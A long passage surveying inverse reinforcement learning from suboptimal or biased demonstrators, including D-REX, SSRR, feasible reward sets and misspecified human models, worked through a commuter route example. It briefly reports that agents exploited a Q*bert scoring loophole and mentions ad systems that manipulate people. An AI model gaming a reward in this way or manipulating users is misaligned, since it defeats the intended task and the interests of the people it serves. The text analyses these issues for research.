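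For a single decision, the noise adds no information about the commuter. Suppose D-REX compares the clone's trips with fully random ones. The clone takes Park Road and the random trip takes the Highway with probability 0.72 × 1/3, and the reverse happens with probability 0.18 × 1/3. Park Road therefore ranks higher in 80% of the pairs that contain both routes, the same 4-to-1 odds as in the original log. The fitted weights are (0.64, 1.33), the same as in the ordinary Boltzmann model. The nervous commuter's weights are also unchanged at (0.14, 2.03), because the clone reproduces the habit of avoiding the Highway and random behaviour does not.

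On longer tasks, D-REX can do much better than its demonstrator. The table compares its Atari scores with those of T-REX, which learned from different demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
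| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat its best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. Both methods' scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The Q*bert scores are poor evidence of an accurate reward. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX found a repeatable trick that was not in any of the demonstrations, even though its learned reward predicted scores badly.

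Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, identify a flaw in how D-REX uses the noise levels. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the only terms in the ranking likelihood that depend on r₂ are

log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

By symmetry, the best value of r₂ is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same middle reward as 0%, 50% and 100%.

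In ten simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues found that performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. A fitted curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, gets a rough reward from adversarial IRL, uses it to score noisy trajectories and fits an S-curve g(η) to the scores. It then trains a new reward function to minimise the average of

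( r(τ) − g(η) )²

so the size of each noise level now matters. They also add noise while training the rough reward, to make it more reliable on noisy behaviour.

| Simulated robot | Correlation with true reward, D-REX | Correlation with true reward, SSRR | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
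| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that requires knowing the true reward. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. The arm's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, but a quarter of its attempts failed.

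SSRR still relies on noise to produce bad behaviour. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that how much noise harms performance depends on whether it hits a critical moment, and that random noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. It also warns that a policy trained on a fixed learned reward can reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward is unreliable.

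### Failed attempts

A label that says only "success" or "failure" is easier to give than a ranking. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) extend maximum causal entropy to use both kinds of demonstration. The learner matches the average features of the successes while moving away from those of the failures. Osa and colleagues give its objective as

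maximise H(π) + Σ wₖzₖ − (λ/2)‖w‖²

H(π) is the causal entropy, zₖ is the difference between the learner's and the failures' averages for feature k, and w is a set of weights learned from the failures. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner keeps separate weights for the successes.

For a given policy, setting the derivative with respect to wₖ to zero gives wₖ = zₖ/λ. The learner gives most weight to the features that differ most from the failures, whether or not those features caused the failure. Suppose every successful trip used Park Road, and the one failure was a Highway trip that ended with a flat tyre. The differences are 1 − 3 = −2 for speed and 2 − 0 = 2 for quiet, so the learner gives speed a negative weight even though the flat tyre caused the failure.

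The method works best when failures are varied enough for accidental differences to cancel out. It also needs a linear reward with known features. An earlier method by Grollman and Billard, which Brown and colleagues describe in the T-REX paper, required more from the analyst, who had to sort failed attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

### Estimating expertise

A learner can also try to work out who is good at the task without any labels. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators share the same true weights w, but that demonstrator i acts on w + bᵢ and chooses with sharpness βᵢ:

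πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp( βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) )

Here Qᵢ is the soft action value under the weights w + bᵢ. The bias bᵢ represents a mistaken idea of what matters, and βᵢ represents how consistently the demonstrator acts on it. The learner fits w and every bᵢ and βᵢ together by maximum likelihood. If Δᵢ is demonstrator i's observed features minus those the model predicts, the gradients are

- for the shared weights: Σ βᵢΔᵢ
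- for demonstrator i's bias: βᵢΔᵢ
- for demonstrator i's sharpness: (w + bᵢ)·Δᵢ

Erratic demonstrators have a low βᵢ, so they influence the shared weights less. βᵢ rises when a demonstrator earns more reward, by their own standards, than the model predicts. Beliaev and Pedarsani report that the method was effective on both simulated and human demonstrations.

They prove that the true weights maximise the likelihood, but other weights do too, because adding any vector to w and subtracting it from every bᵢ leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose the original commuter and the nervous one have the same real preferences. With β fixed at 1, their separate fits are (0.64, 1.33) and (0.14, 2.03). The shared weights could equal either fit, or anything else, with the biases making up the difference. Penalising the squared biases would give the midpoint, (0.39, 1.68). With nine nervous commuters for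 every calm one, it would give (0.19, 1.96), close to the nervous commuter's weights. The method can therefore correct individual quirks, but not a bias that most demonstrators share.

### Bounds with one optimal demonstrator

The methods so far return a single reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) instead keep the whole feasible reward set. They assume one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, each with a known limit ξᵢ on how far its value falls below the optimal demonstrator's. Their example is a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and beginners.

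Let ζ(s, a) be the value lost by taking an action that the optimal demonstrator avoids. Optimality alone requires only that ζ is not negative. A weaker demonstrator who sometimes takes such actions adds an upper limit, for every starting state:

Σ dᵢ(s) Σ πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

where dᵢ(s) is the discounted number of visits to s, and the inner sum covers the actions the optimal demonstrator avoids. If someone often takes an action and still does nearly as well as the best, the action cannot be very bad.

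To apply this to the commuter, fix the scale by making both weights non-negative and their sum 1. Let w be the weight on speed, so 1 − w is the weight on quiet. A neighbour who always chooses the best route takes Park Road every day, which shows only that w is between 0 and 0.5. Park Road then beats the Highway by 2 − 4w and Back Street by 1. If we know that the commuter's 100 trips fall at most 0.25 below the best on average, then

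0.18 × (2 − 4w) + 0.10 × 1 ≤ 0.25

and w must be at least 0.29. The commuter's mistakes have removed more than half of the range that perfect behaviour left open.

A weaker demonstrator adds nothing if they behave exactly like the best one, or if the bound on their suboptimality is so loose that every reward satisfies it. The most informative are those who act differently but do almost as well. However, Poiani and colleagues prove that adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one never makes the feasible set easier to estimate, and can make it much harder when the weaker ones take some actions only rarely. If the bounds are small enough compared with the probabilities of those actions, sampling every state and action equally often is as efficient as any method can be, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

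### Bounds without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. Each demonstrator k comes with a bound εₖ on their suboptimality gap, and a reward is feasible if it respects every bound:

gap(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k

Here dₖ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, because a bound on the gap would be meaningless if we could shrink them at will.

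The gap contains the best achievable value, which depends on the unknown reward. To keep the problem linear, Kim and colleagues introduce a number v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every k

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first line makes v at least as large as the best achievable value. The second keeps v from exceeding any demonstrator's value by more than their bound. Both are linear in r and v, so a linear program can search the feasible set.

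For the commuter, v is a single number. It must be at least each route's reward, which is 3w for the Highway, 2 − w for Park Road and 1 − w for Back Street. The logged trips have an average reward of 1.54 − 0.28w, and v may exceed that average by no more than the bound.

| Bound on the commuter's gap | Weights on speed that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 to 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
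| 0.10 | 0.50 only |
| Below 0.10 | None |

Under a bound of 0.25, we can no longer tell from the log whether Park Road or the Highway is best. They tie at w = 0.5, and values above that, which the optimal neighbour's choices had ruled out, are now possible.

Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set of rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when the new bound is smaller than the new demonstrator's largest gap under any reward still in the set.

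Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose earlier demonstrators have visited N state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of their time elsewhere. One feasible reward gives 1/N to each visited pair and nothing to the rest, which makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. The newcomer's gap under this reward is α/N, so a bound on the gap below α/N rules out this reward. With 100 visited pairs and 30% of the newcomer's time spent elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.003, which is less strict than it sounds because the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1.

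### When the feasible set is accurate enough

Kim and colleagues measure how well the set of remaining rewards identifies the behaviour of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. If d* is the share of time this demonstrator spends in each state-action pair, the mismatch is the largest gap that d* has under any reward in the set. When the mismatch is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set. Both recovery theorems assume that the supplied bounds do not exclude the rewards we want to recover.

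The first theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal:

mismatch ≤ min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε )

The minimum is over all mixtures, where d is the weighted average of the demonstrators' shares of time, ε is the average of their bounds with the same weights, and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between d and d*. The inequality holds because a mixture's gap is the average of its members' gaps, so it is at most ε, and replacing d with d* changes the value by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, since no reward exceeds 1. If a mixture has a bound of 0.02 and spends 5% of its time differently from the optimal policy, the absolute differences add up to 0.10 and the mismatch is at most 0.12.

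The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Take any reward r̃ under which d* has a gap of more than δ. The theorem requires a reference reward r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator k, such that

- demonstrator k's gap under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, so their bound is nearly exact
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′

If such a pair exists for every r̃, the mismatch is at most δ. Demonstrator k's gap under r̃ is the sum of two parts. The optimal policy falls more than δ short of the best value under r̃, and demonstrator k falls at least εₖ − δ short of the optimal policy. The total exceeds εₖ, so r̃ violates the bound and is excluded from the set.

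For example, suppose a neighbour always takes Back Street, the worst route, and we know that this choice falls at most 1 short of the best route. Park Road is worth exactly 1 more than Back Street for every w, and the proof also covers a constant lead. At w = 0.6, the Highway is worth 1.8 and Back Street 0.4, a gap of 1.4, so the bound excludes that weight. It excludes every weight above 0.5 in the same way, which leaves exactly the range in which Park Road is best, although the neighbour never took it. With a looser bound of 1.5, weights up to 0.625 would remain. A bad demonstrator can therefore be as informative as a good one, but only if we know precisely how far their choices fall short of the best route.

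Kim and colleagues prove that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough for the second theorem. They also construct cases where other methods fail even though the first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small mismatch. In one case, there is one nearly optimal demonstrator and many who always choose the wrong action. Maximum entropy with a fixed β for each level of quality adds up their likelihoods, so the bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. They don't change the feasible set, because their bounds are too loose to exclude anything.

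In the counterexample to rankings, the learner is given only that one good and two mediocre demonstrators all beat a bad one, and it assigns all the reward to the mediocre pair's favourite action. The ranking omits that the good demonstrator beats the mediocre ones, and adding those comparisons would fix the example. Rankings have a more basic limitation when two people are equally good overall but skilled at different things, because there is no order to learn from. If we know that one demonstrator beats another by some margin, Kim and colleagues can add this as another linear constraint on the feasible set.

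### Tests with narrow experts

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

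| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The feasible-set learner learned almost everything from the combined demonstrations of 20 narrow experts, while maximum entropy barely benefited from them. Because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal's shortcut, a method that fits the combined data learns to ignore it too.

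The measure is more lenient than inverse learning error. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, since it makes every policy optimal. The learner avoids this reward by choosing the feasible one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a weak baseline policy. The maximum-entropy learner also used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the test provides little evidence about methods that estimate each demonstrator's expertise, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

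The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each task was an arithmetic question whose answer required a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After the model was trained on 2,000 tasks, the researchers checked how often it scored a correct chain above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

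The feasible-set learner also received a baseline in which every tool name was "unknown", which marked that word as a sign of bad work. Maximum entropy had no such baseline, and the word appeared in most of its training data, so some of the difference may come from the baseline rather than the bounds. Even with every tool covered, the better method failed to prefer the correct chain about a quarter of the time.

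### Where the bounds come from

The main weakness of the feasible-set approach is that someone has to supply the bounds. The Boltzmann fit puts the commuter's weight on speed at 0.32, where the gap is 0.23, so a bound of 0.25 keeps that weight but a bound of 0.20 excludes it. If that fit is right, a bound only 0.03 too low excludes the true weights. The learner can't detect this error, because the set becomes empty only when the bound falls below 0.10. A loose bound is safer but less informative, and at 0.46 the set includes a weight of zero on speed.

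The gap is defined by the reward, so knowing the gap requires already knowing something about the reward. A racing team can bound a driver's gap from lap times only because it knows the driver wants a fast lap, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how well a commuter balances speed against quiet.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring violated constraints and performance on validation data. Violated constraints would show that a bound of 0.05 is too tight for the commuter, but not that 0.20 is too loose. Measuring performance requires a standard of good behaviour independent of the learned reward. In their experiments, they gave every demonstrator a bound of 0.1, whether the person knew one portal or all 20. The good results suggest that rough bounds can sometimes be enough, but the experiments did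 not vary the bounds to see how wrong they can be.

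## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the learner can't work out the demonstrator's behavioural model from the demonstrations alone, even with unlimited data.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, the procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

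p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. One such planner produces π whatever the reward.

Suppose a commuter takes Park Road every day. All five of these pairs fit:

| How the commuter decides | Reward function | Best route for the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 0.64 for speed, 1.33 for quiet | Park Road |
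| Takes the worst route | −0.64 for speed, −1.33 for quiet | Back Street |
| Takes Park Road whatever the reward | 0 for every route | All equal |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for Park Road, 0 for the others | Park Road |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for Park Road, 0 for the others | Highway or Back Street |

The commuter in the second row dislikes both speed and quiet and always picks the route they will like least. This person is the exact opposite of the one in the first row but behaves identically. The same reversal works for the commuter who used all three routes. If we reverse the signs of both the weights and β, the two changes cancel in the Boltzmann formula:

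exp( (−β)(−w)·φ(a) ) = exp( β w·φ(a) )

Both versions predict the same 100 trips and the same 26% share of trips for the new tunnel. Observing the commuter in more environments can reduce the usual ambiguity of IRL, but it cannot distinguish between these two versions.

Hedging doesn't guarantee the learner a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy a learner follows, if it knows nothing about the reward function, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If each route is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An app that picks one of the three routes at random loses 4/3 on average when one route is worth 1 and the others −1.

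### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When several theories fit the data equally well, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the absurd pairs are among the simplest:

1. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R).
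2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which produces the policy π.
3. Add a few lines that turn π into "always follow π" with a reward of zero, or into a reward of 1 for every action that π takes and 0 for every other action.

The extra lines have a fixed length, however complicated the person is, so the absurd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for something, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and people also differ in what they judge irrational, and one person may change their mind. Even someone who knew π completely would have to make many such judgements to arrive at a sensible pair.

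The proof about exact opposites does not depend on this argument. Let the reversed planner −p be defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible with π whenever (p, R) is, and converting one pair into the other takes only two minus signs.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name. Pairs that are "nearly as simple" as each other can also differ in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. However, that preference would come from the conventions of the language, and no observation of the person could change it.

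### Assumptions and evidence beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

A weak assumption about the demonstrator can rule out many rewards. Suppose only that the commuter with 100 mixed trips does better than someone who picks routes at random. This excludes the reversed weights, under which the logged trips are worth −2.86 on average and random trips −2.19. It also excludes the reward of zero. But we still can't distinguish nervousness about merging from indifference to speed, because the nervous commuter does better than random choice under both explanations.

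Some uses of an inferred reward depend on these assumptions more than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars from their choices. Gillingham and colleagues predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and benefit most citizens. A model with reversed preferences and reversed planning would predict the same purchases, revenue and emissions, but would imply that most citizens lose. Researchers could use sales figures to test the predictions about purchases, revenue and emissions, but not the claim about who benefits.

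Another remedy is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand, judging by his confidence. Either motive would explain her call, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

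If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low. To do this, we would need to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish in a brain. We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand, but this would help only because we already assume that she acts fairly sensibly on what she knows. Asking her also provides evidence, though people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions.

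The choice of planner matters even more when the learner can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements. If it assumes that people always act rationally, it will infer from the resulting purchases that they like the products. Another planner-reward pair keeps the original reward and treats the purchases as mistakes. Both pairs fit the behaviour, so the system needs a normative assumption to recognise manipulation.

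### Which wrong models do no harm

In practice, learners use a standard behavioural model and rely on it being close enough to the demonstrator's actual behaviour. When it isn't, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of Alice and her unfinished paper.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the demonstrator's real way of turning rewards into policies. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*) and returns some reward R̂ that would explain it:

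f(R̂) = g(R*)

An error in the model of the demonstrator is harmless if the learned reward always ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and Abate also require that the assumed model can explain every policy the true model produces, and that the assumed model would lead to the right ranking if it were correct.

| Behavioural model | What it determines when correct | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
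|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Which policies are best | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

Their theorem for the middle row is that, for any β > 0, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a different g exactly when g is also Boltzmann-rational, with the same transition probabilities and discount factor but a different positive β. The demonstrator's β may depend on the reward. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy, and any reward function is possible.

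The commuter's single decision shows why β is the only part of the model that can be wrong without changing how the learner ranks policies. A wrong β multiplies all the inferred weights by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Any other error changes some differences in inferred reward by a larger factor than others. Because policies include mixtures of routes, this always puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. For example, nervousness raises Park Road's apparent lead over the Highway from 1.39 to 3.78, but its lead over Back Street only from 1.97 to 2.17. The learner therefore wrongly ranks Back Street above the Highway.

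The requirement is looser if the learner only needs to identify the best policies. The Boltzmann model then tolerates any g that, for every reward, takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. The nervous commuter's best route, Park Road, is also the one they take most often, so the app still recommends the right route. But a general habit of nervousness fails this condition, because a commuter with weights of 2 for speed and 1 for quiet would be better off on the Highway and might still avoid it. The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error even under this looser requirement.

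Even a slightly wrong discount factor can be harmful. Suppose the learner assumes 0.9, but the commuter's discount factor is 0.91, and the app will plan with 0.91. In the earlier example of potential-based shaping, the petrol station on Park Road had a potential of 10. A potential of 1,000 would add 900 to the reward for the first leg and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. Discounted at 0.9, the 1,000 becomes 900, so the two changes cancel and the learner cannot rule out this reward. Discounted at 0.91, it becomes 910, so Park Road loses 10 points, about three times its total reward of 3.31.

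Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however close the two discount factors are, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The STARC distance between reward functions runs from 0 to 1, and no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed. The same holds when the model of the transition probabilities is slightly wrong. These are worst cases, and a learning algorithm that favours small rewards would never choose a potential of 1,000 for a petrol station.

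### How much a small error matters

The Skalse–Abate theorems rule out general guarantees but do not show how large the error usually is. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π*(a | s) log( π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) )

Here π* is the person's real policy and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for the same reward. The divergence is zero when the two match. For the nervous commuter and a Boltzmann model with the true weights, it is 0.13. Hong and colleagues measure reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, which is 0.74 here.

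The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as when a commuter leaves home. However small a divergence we allow between the model and the demonstrator, some demonstrator stays within it in every state and for every reward, yet causes a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when the recorded actions are the demonstrator's most likely ones.

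The adversary changes behaviour only at the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers they like. The adversary makes numbers in a tiny interval around the recorded choice a billion times more likely, but only if θ is below 0.001. If the interval is narrow enough, the person almost never chooses a number in it, so their overall behaviour hardly changes. But the recorded choice is in the interval, so it is strong evidence that θ is below 0.001. A learner using the ordinary Boltzmann model does not account for this and may infer a very different θ.

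Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely and give conditions that rule it out. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The first average is over possible datasets, and the second is over the states that the person visits. The bound requires a single best-fitting reward and strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action must curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c, under both the real policy and the assumed one. Roughly, if raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising the parameter further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

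Even when the bound holds, it may not be very useful. The Boltzmann model has a c of about 0.15 between the original commuter's weights and the nervous commuter's. If the real behaviour also met the condition, the bound on the squared error would be about 1.8. The actual squared error is less than half that, but a squared error of 1.8 would be enough to give speed a negative weight.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ̃, the average divergence is at most

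2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size of the reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this comes to 11. For comparison, a person who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that picks among five actions at random. The formula therefore shows that the divergence goes to zero as the two discount factors converge, but gives little reassurance about an error of 0.01.

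The experiments are more encouraging, since small divergences came with small reward errors in every simulation. On three grids, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong and people who were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, they simulated players who misjudged the thrusters and players who were still learning. The team then trained a clone on the play of ten real people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity, and tested models ranging from near-optimal play to the clone itself. The reward error fell as the model approached the clone.

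However, the reward in each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A learner with so few candidates cannot choose something like a potential of 1,000 at the petrol station. Skalse and Abate object to assuming a unique best fit and to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which is a poor guide to whether two rewards rank policies alike.

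The two analyses are compatible because they consider different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including those close to zero. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with weights of 0.01 for speed and 0.02 for quiet takes Park Road 33.9% of the time, and one with both signs reversed takes it 32.8% of the time. A tiny error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preferences, and Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any continuous behavioural model. They also note that few people are so nearly indifferent, and suggest excluding rewards this close to zero. Restricting the candidate rewards makes the inference more stable, as long as the true reward is still among them.

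### When biased behaviour reveals more

A bias that the learner understands can be an advantage. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe biases as changes to the equation that an optimal planner solves:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random slips | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
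| Illusion of control | Raise each probability T to a power n above 1, then rescale |
| Optimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Count a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss r as −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Attention to peaks | Count the largest reward on the way instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or stop planning after h steps |
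| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace the bracket with (r + V) / (1 + kV) |

They simulated each bias at many strengths in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias and its strength, and computed exact probabilities for 64 candidate rewards. Its score was the average log probability it gave the true reward. With enough data, the learner scored better than it did with a perfectly rational demonstrator for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Optimism gave the best result. The pattern was similar in a grid environment, and a driving simulation with short-sighted drivers confirmed that bias can help.

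In the railway crossing example, the main road is worth 1. The crossing is closed half the time, and the shortcut is then worth −5. We want to know whether a driver values the shortcut at 3 or 6 when the crossing is open. A rational driver takes the main road in either case, because the shortcut is worth only −1 or 0.5 on average, so we learn nothing from the choice. An optimist who believes the crossing is open 70% of the time values the shortcut at 0.6 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. This driver takes the main road in the first case and the shortcut in the second, so we can infer the value from the choice.

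The same choice misleads a learner that doesn't account for the driver's optimism. If it assumes the driver knows the true odds, it can explain the shortcut only by inferring that an open crossing is worth at least 7. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise.

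These simulations show that a correct model of a bias is valuable, but they don't show how to obtain one. Comparing each bias at its best strength also favours the biases, since a learner can't choose how optimistic its demonstrator will be.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the method starts with a flexible planner that is close to noisily rational and adapts it to fit a systematically biased agent. The method avoids the impossibility result because that starting point is a normative assumption. It also relies on demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

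Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, object that such a flexible planner is also hard to interpret. They instead describe the decision-maker with a few meaningful parameters. The analyst fixes the normative parameters as a standard of good behaviour, and the learner estimates the descriptive ones from the data. Ordinary IRL estimates only the reward, but this approach can also fix the reward and estimate the biases.

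Jarrett and colleagues' main example is a decision-maker who may have a wrong model of the environment and biased beliefs, and who is penalised for complexity in choosing actions, modelling the environment and updating beliefs. The estimated penalties could help describe, for instance, how flexible a doctor's decisions seem or how readily the doctor accepts surprising results. The researchers accept that some normative assumptions are necessary, but argue that they need not be as strong as perfect optimality.

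For the nervous commuter, we could add a penalty for merging to the reward model. The log contains 2 Highway trips, 88 on Park Road and 10 on Back Street. These supply two log-odds, which are too few to determine the speed weight, the quiet weight and the penalty together. If we fix the penalty at zero, the fitted weights on speed and quiet are (0.14, 2.03). If we instead fix the weights at (0.64, 1.33), perhaps because we have trips from before the nervousness began, the fitted penalty is about 2.4. The app's model then implies that the commuter still values speed and would benefit from a fast route without merging.
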